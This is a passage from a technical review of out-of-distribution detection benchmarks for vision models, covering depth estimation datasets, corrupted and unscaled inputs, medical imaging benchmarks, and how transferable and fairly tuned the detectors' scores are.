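Averaging also hides small objects. If an unfamiliar animal covers 2% of the picture and its pixels are ten times as uncertain as the rest, the mean rises by only 18%. Ordinary clutter could easily raise it more, since uncertainty tends to be high at the edges of objects, as Charpentier and colleagues found for Natural Posterior Network. Tests that use these averages therefore measure whether a detector can detect a new kind of scene, but provide little evidence that it would detect a new object in a familiar one.

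### Training on rooms

In their 2021 paper, Charpentier and colleagues trained three models on NYU and used KITTI and two LSUN categories, classrooms and churches, as out-of-distribution data. The table gives AUPR out of 100, with in-distribution data as the positive class.

| | Dropout | Evidential Regression | Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms, epistemic | 83.9 | 70.2 | 89.1 |
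| Classrooms, aleatoric | 95.3 | 58.7 | 94.1 |
| Churches, epistemic | 83.2 | 64.0 | 90.6 |
| Churches, aleatoric | 97.7 | 56.7 | 98.7 |
| KITTI, epistemic | 84.9 | 62.7 | 93.2 |
| KITTI, aleatoric | 98.1 | 56.6 | 98.9 |
| Typical depth error on NYU (cm) | 47.0 | 28.9 | 29.7 |

Natural Posterior Network has the best epistemic score on all three sets, but Charpentier and colleagues trained each model only once on NYU, rather than five times as on their other datasets, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also don't report the number of OOD images, so the chance level is unknown. Evidential Regression's score of 56.6, the lowest, is possible only if ID images make up at most about 77% of the test set, but within that limit it could still be better or worse than guessing.

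The aleatoric scores are surprisingly high for a measure of noise. The aleatoric scores of both Dropout and Natural Posterior Network beat Natural Posterior Network's epistemic score on every set. A user who only wanted to separate these datasets could use the spread that an ordinary network predicts around its depth estimate, without fitting a density. High scores on these dataset pairs are therefore weak evidence that a method has measured lack of knowledge.

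Here too, a more accurate method isn't necessarily better at detecting OOD inputs. Evidential Regression predicts depth most accurately but is the worst at detecting OOD scenes, while dropout has by far the largest depth error.

### Training on streets

The high aleatoric scores may be due to distance. If a model predicts larger errors for surfaces farther away, it will assign more uncertainty to a street than to a room, whether or not it was trained on streets. Reversing the pair tests this explanation, because the OOD scenes are then the closer ones.

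Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) ran the test in both directions in *Regression Prior Networks*. The table gives the AUROC of two OOD scores for an ensemble of five networks. Total variance combines the spread the networks predict with the variance between their predictions. Relative disagreement measures how far apart the predictions are compared with the predicted spread.

| ID data | OOD data | Total variance | Relative disagreement |
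|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | LSUN bedrooms | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| NYU | LSUN churches | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| NYU | KITTI | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| KITTI | LSUN bedrooms | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| KITTI | LSUN churches | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| KITTI | NYU | 0.02 | 0.81 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means that the ensemble was less certain about a street than about a room in 98% of pairs, although it had trained only on streets. Malinin and colleagues explain that the networks predict very short distances for the OOD images, and that variance shrinks with distance. Suppose two networks predict 20 and 22 metres for a pixel, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. For another pixel they predict 2.0 and 2.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between the predictions is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the relative disagreement is

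(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

which is 2 in both cases. It does not depend on the scale, and it keeps the AUROC above 0.65 in all six tests.

Preparing the images adds to the problem. KITTI's images are about 3.3 times as wide as they are high, so Malinin and colleagues cropped each OOD image around its centre to the same shape and then rescaled it. At KITTI's average width of 1,242 pixels, an indoor photograph of 640 by 480 pixels would lose 60% of its height and then be enlarged almost twofold. An object that looks twice as large looks half as far away, so the enlargement makes nearby rooms seem even nearer.

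A simple control is to use the average predicted depth as the OOD score. If this score separates the two datasets as well as a detector does, the detector may be measuring only distance, just as a detector for withheld seasons may be measuring only temperature.

NYU also contains bedrooms, so the bedroom images are OOD only in that different people took them with different cameras. A low AUROC may therefore be the right result. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that defining OOD is "non-trivial", especially for depth estimation, and settle for treating a different dataset as OOD.

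Malinin and colleagues also tried training a network to be uncertain on sample OOD data, using KITTI images for the NYU model. Giving these images more weight raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.88, but the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 85% to 56%. The researchers suspect that the two tasks interfere, since depth depends on local features while recognising a dataset requires global ones.

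### ApolloScape and the evidential method

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Evidential Regression, uses a third set of OOD scenes. Amini and colleagues trained networks on more than 27,000 NYU images and tested them on ApolloScape, a collection of outdoor driving scenes. They averaged the entropy over each image's pixels and found clearly higher values for the driving scenes, with results comparable to those of dropout and ensembles.

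The distance effect cannot easily explain this result. Amini and colleagues trained the networks to predict values proportional to the inverse of depth, so a surface at 2 metres has a value 25 times as large as one at 50 metres. If the uncertainty grew with the predicted value, it should have been lower for the driving scenes than for the rooms.

Other researchers have questioned what the method measures. For each pixel, the network outputs four numbers, one of which, ν, represents the amount of evidence. The two uncertainties are linked by

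epistemic = aleatoric / √ν

so if ν varies little between images, both rank the images in nearly the same order. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) repeats the NYU experiment and concludes that the epistemic score is nearly equivalent to the width of the predicted distribution, which normally represents noise. A plain network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation could separate the two datasets too. With longer training, its standard deviation became a worse guide to the size of its errors but a better separator of NYU and ApolloScape. This supports the same reading of dropout's high aleatoric scores, which is that the predicted noise can grow in unfamiliar scenes even though the theory assigns that job to another quantity.

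Results for the evidential method also conflict. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023) found an evidential model about as good as dropout and an ensemble on ApolloScape, but in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) it separated the datasets least of the methods tested. For separating NYU from KITTI, Malinin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for the method, but Charpentier and colleagues found it the worst of those they compared. The measures differ, but the method's ranking clearly depends on training details that a single published score does not capture.

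### Detecting a scene by trying to redraw it

Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023) took a different approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*. It works on a depth model that has already been trained:

1. Freeze the part of the model that turns an image into features.
2. Train a second network to redraw the original image from those features, using only ID images.
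3. For a new image, compare the redrawn version with the original. At each pixel, take the largest difference among the three colour channels.
4. Average over the pixels. A large average error marks the image as OOD.

For models trained on NYU, the OOD data were 300 outdoor pictures from Places365, of scenes such as cliffs, harbours and highways. For models trained on KITTI, there were three OOD sets of 300 images each: indoor pictures from Places365, pictures of Indian streets, and computer-generated driving scenes from virtual KITTI.

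The table compares the AUROC, out of 100, of redrawing and three of the paper's four uncertainty methods. The flip method compares the depth predicted for an image with the depth predicted for its mirror image. In the log-likelihood method, the network learns to predict the spread of its own errors.

| Depth model and ID data | OOD data | Flip | Log-likelihood | Dropout | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
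| Monodepth2, NYU | Places365, outdoor | 56.4 | 77.3 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Pixelformer, NYU | Places365, outdoor | 79.1 | 40.7 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Places365, indoor | 97.4 | 34.0 | 25.5 | 99.4 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Indian streets | 59.6 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 89.3 |
| Monodepth2, KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 76.0 | 26.0 | 36.5 | 99.4 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Places365, indoor | 94.2 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 99.7 |
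| MonoViT, KITTI | Indian streets | 46.5 | 35.3 | 64.2 | 96.0 |
| MonoViT, KITTI | Virtual KITTI | 68.0 | 25.4 | 51.4 | 97.5 |

Redrawing has the highest AUROC in seven of the eight rows. The gap is especially wide at a practical threshold. With MonoViT, when each detector accepts 95% of KITTI images, redrawing also accepts 15% of the images of Indian streets, while dropout accepts 83%.

The table also shows why Hornauer and colleagues score each OOD set separately, whereas an earlier evaluation merged Places365 and the Indian streets. With Monodepth2, the flip method scores 97.4 on Places365 and 59.6 on the Indian streets. Merging equal numbers of images would give 78.5, hiding that the method barely distinguishes Indian streets from German ones, even though it reliably separates scenes such as kitchens from streets.

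Distance does not explain all the failures on KITTI. The log-likelihood method scores only about 25 on virtual KITTI, whose street scenes are much like the real ones.

Redrawing detects OOD scenes because the second network gets their colours wrong. Hornauer and colleagues observed that it reproduces the outlines of these scenes but not their colours, because it has learned the colour schemes of the training data. The near-perfect scores on virtual KITTI may therefore reflect the look of computer graphics. The detector might flag a familiar German street filmed by a camera with a different colour balance, and miss an unfamiliar vehicle in ordinary colours. Changing the colour balance of KITTI's own test images would show how strong this effect is.

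The depth model's features matter for detection. When Hornauer and colleagues trained the whole redrawing system from scratch without them, it could redraw almost anything, and its average AUROC over the three KITTI tests was 52 with one architecture and 35 with the other. With the frozen features, the averages were 96 and 98.

### An unfamiliar scene can still get the right depth

As with the withheld seasons, a dataset label does not show whether the model's predictions are wrong. Charpentier and colleagues note that it still makes sense to estimate depth in a classroom or a street, but not to classify a Japanese character as a digit. They suggest this is why their model separated the depth datasets less clearly than the handwritten ones.

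Virtual KITTI's out-of-distribution label does match a real loss of accuracy. Monodepth2's average relative error rises from 9% on KITTI to 31% on virtual KITTI. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, a common test of accuracy, falls from 91% to 51%, so about half still pass. The same comparison is impossible for Places365 and LSUN because their photographs come without measured depths.

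Researchers can instead label images by depth error. They pick a limit, such as an average relative error of 25%, and the detector has to flag every image whose error exceeds it, whichever dataset the image comes from. The following made-up example compares the two kinds of label for a model trained on images of rooms.

| Image | Depth error | OOD score (high means familiar) | Label by dataset | Label by error |
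|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 6% | 0.9 | ID | Acceptable |
| Office | 8% | 0.8 | ID | Acceptable |
| Street | 10% | 0.7 | OOD | Acceptable |
| Harbour | 35% | 0.4 | OOD | Failure |
| Room with a large mirror | 40% | 0.3 | ID | Failure |
| Cliff | 60% | 0.2 | OOD | Failure |

With dataset labels, the detector orders seven of nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. With error labels, its AUROC is 1. Its two mistakes under the dataset labels were that it rated a street reliable when the model handled it well and a room unreliable when the model got it wrong. A user would want both ratings.

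Error labels have drawbacks too. They require measured depths, change with the model and the error limit, and mix unfamiliar scenes with familiar but difficult ones, such as the mirror. A detector chosen on error labels may also be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar data, and vice versa. Malinin and colleagues tested both tasks on a table of power-plant readings. Total variance was the better guide to the ensemble's errors, covering 23% of the gap between random and ideal rejection, while relative disagreement covered almost none. Relative disagreement was better at detecting rows from another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.35 for total variance.

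*Density-Regression* (2024) still uses ApolloScape as the OOD set for a model trained on NYU, but tests whether the predicted uncertainty matches the actual errors there. A model can do well on this test by predicting high uncertainty where its errors on outdoor scenes are large, even if it doesn't identify them as outdoor scenes.

### What is still unfamiliar to a depth foundation model?

Classifying whole datasets as in-distribution or OOD makes less sense for foundation models, which learn from many sources. Landgraf and colleagues report that the first version of Depth Anything, a widely used foundation model, learned from 1.5 million labelled images from six public datasets and about 62 million unlabelled images from eight. Street images may be OOD for a model trained only on indoor scenes, but not necessarily for Depth Anything. Its second version replaced the real labelled images with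 synthetic ones, so even computer-generated streets may be close to its training data.

Landgraf and colleagues added five uncertainty methods to the second version and fine-tuned it on each of four datasets, covering rooms, city streets, household objects and aerial photographs. They favoured training the network to predict a mean and a variance for each pixel, which gave reliable uncertainties with about the same accuracy and computing time as the original. They did not use one dataset as OOD data for another, and only the household-object dataset had a planned shift, from synthetic training images to real test images. The results are therefore better evidence about finding errors in the target setting than about detecting OOD scenes.

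Large errors remain, and many occur in ordinary scenes. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) tested recent models, without fine-tuning, on everyday indoor and outdoor scenes. The models still failed on some images, mostly because they got the overall scale wrong. If a model places every surface at 1.5 times its true distance, the shape of the scene is correct, but the relative error is 50% and no pixel is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. It is hard to keep attributing scale errors to OOD scenes, as earlier papers usually did, when they occur in ordinary ones.

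Results for *FoundationGeo* (2026) also show that scale is difficult. The base model's relative error averages 4.9% when the evaluation ignores overall scale and offset. When the model has to give distances in metres, its error on HAMMER, a set of scenes centred on objects, is 22.4%, the best result in the comparison. Close-up scenes of objects may therefore still be OOD. So may aerial and endoscopic images, specialised subjects that *What the Averages Hide* leaves out of its test. But a high error alone does not prove that a scene is unfamiliar, because the image may contain too few clues to its scale.

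Comparing several models helps to separate these cases. *What the Averages Hide* distinguishes failures specific to one model from failures that most models share. If other models get the depth right, the picture contains enough information, and the failure suggests that the one model hasn't learned to use it. An OOD label is meant to capture roughly this kind of failure. A shared failure is more ambiguous, because the models may all lack training images like this one, or the photograph may fit both a small scene nearby and a large one far away. In the second case, more training images would not settle the distance, and a detector could at most report that the scale is uncertain.

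## Should corrupted and out-of-range inputs count as out of distribution?

Researchers can also make OOD inputs by corrupting the ordinary test images with noise, blur or fog, or by skipping a preprocessing step so that the input values fall outside the range used in training. A foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it as OOD.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

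The standard corrupted sets come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity, and also released a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
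| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving or approaching camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretched regions, enlarged small pictures, lossy storage |

Gaussian noise is the simplest to write down. In a version of the code adapted for the software library YAMLE, a colour value x between 0 and 255 becomes

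x′ = 255 · clip(x/255 + c·ε, 0, 1)

where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The constant c sets the strength.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, images up to 32 pixels a side | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| c, images over 64 pixels a side | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

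The same severity level therefore represents different amounts of corruption on different datasets. At severity 5, the noise is almost four times as strong on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. It turns about 19% of mid-grey values fully dark or fully bright on ImageNet, and almost none on CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corrupted image also has some extra compression. A detector that separates ImageNet-C from the original images might be partly detecting that compression. Saving the clean images in the same way would remove this difference.

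Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure accuracy, not detection. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50's errors were 57% as large as AlexNet's under changes of brightness, but 89% as large under frosted-glass blur. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that were not in the training data. The same rule makes sense for detection, since blurred images are not new to a network that has trained on them.

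RoboDepth, a 2023 benchmark, is the counterpart for depth estimation and also measures accuracy. Its 18 corruptions fall into three groups: weather and lighting, sensor failure and movement, and faults in data processing. Corrupting an image leaves the measured depths valid, since fog does not change how far away a wall is. Researchers can therefore compare a detector's scores with the model's actual errors, which is an advantage over the borrowed scenes used to test depth models.

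YAMLE also has a version for tables, which changes a value x to x(1 + c·ε), where ε is noise and c rises from 0.1 to 0.5 with severity. The code multiplies the noise by the value itself, although according to its description the noise depends on the column's range. A zero therefore never changes, and in a table rescaled to zero mean, the most typical values are close to zero and hardly change at any severity.

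### How fast does confidence fall?

Both Charpentier papers use CIFAR-10-C to check that a model becomes less confident as the images get worse. They average the evidence over the images at each severity s and divide by a baseline:

confidence ratio = mean evidence at severity s / mean evidence at the baseline

Charpentier and colleagues used severity 1 as the baseline in 2020 and clean images in 2021, so curves from the two papers are not comparable. If the mean evidence is 1,000 on clean images, 400 at severity 1 and 100 at severity 5, the ratio at severity 5 is 0.25 with the 2020 baseline and 0.10 with the 2021 baseline. The 2020 baseline also leaves out the drop from 1,000 to 400, which shows whether the model reacts to mild damage.

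For this test, the 2020 paper used the official CIFAR-10 split instead of its random splits. The images in CIFAR-10-C are corrupted copies of the official test images, and a random split would have put many of the originals in the training set.

In both papers, the new model's confidence fell faster than its competitors' did. In the 2020 comparison, the competitors' confidence stayed about the same even where their accuracy dropped. This is good reason to think that Posterior Network's evidence responds to image quality, but we can learn little about detection from the ratio, because it involves no threshold and never compares a corrupted image with a clean one.

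The ratio also depends on the scale of the score. If the evidence for every image falls from 100 to 50, the ratio is 0.5. Squaring the evidence would change the ratio to 0.25 but leave the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A few images can also dominate the mean. If four images have evidence of 10,000, 10, 10 and 10, and corruption lowers only the first, to 100, the ratio is about 0.01. Reporting the AUROC of clean against corrupted images at each severity would avoid both problems.

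### Images left at 0–255

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the software divides them by 255 before they reach the network. For their out-of-range test, Charpentier and colleagues skipped this division for the OOD images. They argued that any model should easily detect data this far from the training set, but many models did not.

The table gives AUPR scores (out of 100) from the 2020 paper for models trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images are house numbers from SVHN, scaled normally in the first set of results and unscaled in the second. A Prior Network is a single network that, like Posterior Network, outputs a count for each class. Unlike Posterior Network, it learns to give unfamiliar inputs low counts by training on sample OOD data. The two versions of Prior Networks use different training objectives, KL and reverse KL.

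| Network and method | Scaled, epistemic | Unscaled, aleatoric | Unscaled, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, dropout | 41.7 | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| Small network, Prior Network (KL) | 58.0 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
| Small network, Prior Network (reverse KL) | 56.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Small network, Posterior Network | 72.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG16, dropout | 53.6 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| VGG16, Prior Network (KL) | 43.2 | 18.1 | 19.1 |
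| VGG16, Prior Network (reverse KL) | 49.4 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| VGG16, Posterior Network | 77.7 | 91.4 | 99.3 |

The repeated 17.8 is the lowest AUPR possible on this test, according to a calculation that does not appear in the paper. A 20% test split of CIFAR-10 has 12,000 images, and SVHN's test set has 26,032. The ID share is then 12,000/38,032, or 31.6%, which is also what guessing would score. With that share, the minimum-AUPR formula gives

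1 + (0.6845/0.3155) × ln(0.6845) = 0.178

The reverse-KL network's epistemic score was 17.76 out of 100, which equals the minimum to two decimals. The network ranked practically every unscaled house number as more familiar than every ordinary CIFAR-10 image.

The 2021 paper kept the official test set of 10,000 images, which lowers the minimum to 15.4. Distribution Distillation's epistemic score there was 15.8, so it also came close to a complete reversal.

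### Why the networks fail

Leaving out the division multiplies every input value by 255. In a ReLU network without constant terms, this would multiply every logit by 255 too. Logits of 2 and 1, which give the top class a probability of 73%, would become 510 and 255, and the probability would rise to within about 10⁻¹¹¹ of 1. Real networks have constant terms, but these matter less as the input grows. A Prior Network's counts have no upper limit, so they can grow in the same way.

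The Prior Networks had been trained with random noise as their sample OOD data, but the noise values lay within the valid range. Better samples helped only partly. A Prior Network trained on MNIST, with Fashion-MNIST as its OOD sample, had an epistemic AUPR of 87.5 on unscaled Fashion-MNIST images and 9.1 on unscaled Japanese characters. If the test included all 70,000 characters, the lowest possible AUPR would be 8.8.

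Dropout on VGG16 scores nearly the same with and without scaling (53.6 and 53.7). The network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them, may explain this. A common way of keeping dropout active at test time also makes these layers use the mean and spread of the current batch. If every pixel value in a batch is 255 times too large, the first of these layers cancels the factor. The rest of the network would then receive almost the same values for unscaled images as for scaled ones.

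The theorem about Natural Posterior Network's evidence applies to inputs of this kind. Once a growing input stays within one linear piece of the network, its features move away along a straight line. The density along that line must have a finite integral. If its slope is also bounded, the density cannot keep peaking far out, so it must fall to zero, and the evidence falls with it. But the theorem gives no rate for this fall, so it does not guarantee that a factor of 255 is enough. On CIFAR-10, Natural Posterior Network's epistemic score was 94.9, which is high but not perfect.

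### Would a range check do the same job?

A rule that flags any image containing a value above 1 would score 100 on this test, unless some unscaled image were almost entirely black. The rule needs no neural network and never rejects a correctly scaled image. A high score is therefore no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, and a developer worried about unscaled images should add this check instead.

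Such a check misses mistakes that stay within the range. If the software divides by 255 twice, all the values lie between 0 and 0.004 and the picture is practically black, but it still passes the check. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because the input has shrunk rather than grown.

Range checks are also less clear-cut for tables, whose columns often have no natural limits. If n training rows and one new row come from the same source, the chance that the new row falls outside the training range in a given column is at most 2/(n + 1). A strict check could therefore wrongly reject up to 3% of ordinary rows in the Segment data, which has about 1,188 training rows and 18 columns, and up to 0.3% in the motor data, which has about 28,700 training rows and 49 columns. Allowing some margin beyond the training range would remove most of these false alarms and still catch a column in the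 wrong units.

The out-of-range test is more useful for showing which scores fail far from the data. On the motor table in the 2021 paper, the ensemble's aleatoric score was 27.2, close to the minimum of 23.6, while its epistemic score was 99.97. This could happen if each of the five networks gave one class a probability near 1, but the class differed between networks. A user who looked only at the predicted probabilities would have accepted these rows.

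### Is a blurry dog still a dog?

Falling confidence on corrupted images counts as a success in the confidence-ratio test, but flagging the same images counts as an error in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting. Zhang and colleagues add three kinds of shifted images to the ID side of the ImageNet test: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its 75 combinations of corruption and severity; renderings such as drawings from ImageNet-R; and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. The OOD sets stay the same, so a detector has to accept a blurry photo of a dog and still reject an object outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

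They give two reasons not to count blurry images as out of distribution. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. Second, if the detector flags blurry images and the system refuses every flagged image, the system gets no benefit from a classifier that can handle blur.

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in this setting. In the table, GradNorm scores an image by the size of its gradients, SHE compares its features with a stored pattern for each class, and MOS trains the network to sort classes into groups first. The last column is a calculation explained below.

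| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Shifted images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, so the full-spectrum score is a weighted average of the scores for clean and shifted ID images. OpenOOD uses 45,000 clean images and 50,000 shifted ones, of which 30,000 come from ImageNet-R, 10,000 from the usual version of ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 from ImageNet-C. The last column gives the score for shifted images, calculated from these weights and the other two scores. Softmax confidence falls slightly below 50, so it is higher for near-OOD images than for shifted images of known objects slightly more often than not.

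The same weights make Zhang and colleagues' argument look weaker, though. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% on the clean images and 54.4% on the mixture, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. The full-spectrum setting therefore penalises a detector for flagging images that the classifier gets wrong about two thirds of the time. It would often be better to refuse to classify those images.

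One proposal is to label each input by whether the model gets it wrong, as some researchers do with depth errors. A blurry photo of a dog would be acceptable if the classifier still predicted "dog", and a failure if it predicted "cat". But as with depth, the labels would change with every new model.

Training can reduce the conflict. AugMix, which trains on altered copies of each image, raised SHE's full-spectrum score from 61.2 to 69.7, the best near-OOD result in the comparison. It also raised the classifier's accuracy on the mixture to 57.5%. Improving both is better than teaching a detector to accept images that the classifier cannot classify correctly.

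Work from 2026 is still divided: NEO-Tab penalises detectors for flagging covariate shift, while the paper on sparse autoencoders rewards them for it.

### Scanners, stains and surgical smoke

The case for flagging covariate shift is stronger in medicine. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to learn to handle every scanner, so detecting a change of scanner may be more useful than tolerating it. They also object to merging shifted and clean ID images, because the combined score hides whether the detector or the classifier needs work. They report the two kinds of shift separately in their three benchmarks, which are built from 14 datasets.

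| Training task | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising dividing cells (MIDOG) | Other imaging devices | Other cancers, some of them in dogs | Cervical and breast cell samples with other stains |
| Recognising instruments in gall-bladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Medium and heavy smoke | Other operations and instruments | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Telling Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in MRI scans (OASIS-3) | Another scanner, another type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

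The CT scans are hard to place on either side of the boundary between covariate-shifted ID and near-OOD data. They come from the same study as the MRI scans and have the same diagnoses, so by the usual definition they are covariate-shifted ID data. But brain shrinkage, one of the main signs of Alzheimer's disease, is harder to see on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore call a dataset near-OOD if it differs enough that they expect classification to be unreliable. This rule is sensible for a hospital, but it relies on a guess about the classifier. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on the CT scans and on the other type of MRI would show whether the boundary is in the right place.

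They tested 24 detectors on already trained networks. The table gives AUROC out of 100 for three of these detectors when shifted images count as out of distribution. The multi-layer detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network.

| Test data | Softmax confidence | ViM | Multi-layer Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, covariate-shifted | 53.4 | 59.7 | 99.2 |
| Cells, near-OOD | 55.9 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
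| Cells, far-OOD | 80.9 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Surgery, covariate-shifted | 32.0 | 72.4 | 65.1 |
| Surgery, near-OOD | 50.2 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| Surgery, far-OOD | 32.5 | 55.3 | 98.5 |
| Brain scans, covariate-shifted | 37.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Brain scans, near-OOD | 53.5 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Brain scans, far-OOD | 78.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The multi-layer detector averages 96.1 on the near-OOD data here, but in OpenOOD's results for ImageNet it scored 49.7, no better than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its medical scores may be misleading. It does well when both the cancer and the scanner change, but much worse when only the cancer changes. The early layers it uses record edges and colours, which differ between scanners. It also learns how to weight the layers from labelled OOD examples. These apparently come from the same datasets as the test images, an advantage that a detector in use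 would not have.

Softmax confidence fails to detect unfamiliar instruments in surgical images because the classifier is often more confident about them than about familiar ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on its own test images and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs.

The smoke results are harder to judge. Smoke often drifts through parts of the picture without instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise instruments barely responds to it there. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 32, which means it is usually higher for a smoky frame than for a clear one. In OpenMIBOOD this counts as a failure to detect the smoke, but in a full-spectrum test, where smoky frames count as ID, high confidence on them would help the detector's score. For a surgeon, the right choice between these treatments depends on whether the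 classifier still identifies the instrument correctly through the smoke.

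## Does a good benchmark score mean that a detector will work in use?

Users rarely know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so a score is most useful if it carries over to OOD data that the researchers did not test. In a 2021 comparison by Charpentier and colleagues, one detector's score carried over very poorly. The detector was a Prior Network, which is trained with sample OOD data. For CIFAR-10, that sample was images of house numbers from SVHN. The network's epistemic AUPR was 99.9 out of 100 on SVHN but only 59.6 on the celebrity portraits of CelebA. Dropout, which was trained without OOD data, scored 73.1 on SVHN and 71.0 on CelebA.

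The 40-point fall is much larger than the variation between runs. Whether the Prior Network is worse than dropout on portraits is less certain, because the two scores have margins of ±7.9 and ±3.9. If these are standard errors, the 11.5-point gap between the scores has a standard error of √(7.9² + 3.9²) = 8.8 points.

A broader sample of OOD data helps more. In outlier exposure, the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it sees a sample OOD image. Zhang and colleagues used 597 ImageNet classes that share no category with their test sets. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved on the AUROC of an ordinary network's softmax confidence, from 88.0 to 94.8 on near-OOD data and from 90.7 to 96.0 on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-100, the gains were 8.0 and 3.7 points. Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, comes from the same source as the sample images,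 which may partly explain why the near-OOD gains were larger. For the 200-class version of ImageNet, with the other 800 classes as the sample, AUROC rose by 1.5 points on near-OOD data and fell by 1.1 on far-OOD data.

### Does the best detector stay the best?

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar and colleagues ran four detectors on the same 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. One was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing softmax confidence. A Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only three with a tenth of the training data. Neither count is decisive, since two equally good detectors would split 16 independent pairs at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. But the reversal makes sense, because computing the Mahalanobis distance requires estimating the features' spread, which takes a lot of data.

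They also built two artificial datasets to show that neither type of score is always better. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. Softmax confidence is higher there than on the ID points, so its AUROC is 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points. Softmax confidence then has an AUROC of 1, and distance has an AUROC of 0.325.

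A larger and more recent comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), also found that rankings change. It varied the training data, the type of network and the training method, and used statistical tests to identify groups of leading detectors whose performance was too close to separate. On convolutional networks, scores based on how far one class outscores the others were strongest for near-OOD data, while scores based on the arrangement of the features became more competitive as the OOD data moved further away. On vision transformers, the leaders were mostly detectors that measure how well a few main directions can reconstruct an input's features, so a ranking on one kind of network is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

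### Tuning on the test set

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours to compare. Choosing the settings that score best on the OOD test data inflates the result. Suppose 20 settings would all average an AUROC of 0.80 over many OOD sets, but on any one set their scores vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on the test set, but about 0.80 on the next one. Adding more examples from the same test set would not help, because the winning setting really does suit that set.

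According to Zhang and colleagues, the settings for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were chosen using test data in the papers that introduced them. Tuning can change how detectors compare. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned ODIN with OOD samples, it beat their own detector, which was tuned without them, on eight of the 16 pairs, up from four.

A separate OOD validation set avoids the most direct form of this problem. For ImageNet, OpenOOD sets aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. The procedure is:

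1. Run the detector with every candidate setting on the validation images.
2. Keep the setting with the highest AUROC.
3. Run the detector once on the test sets with that setting.

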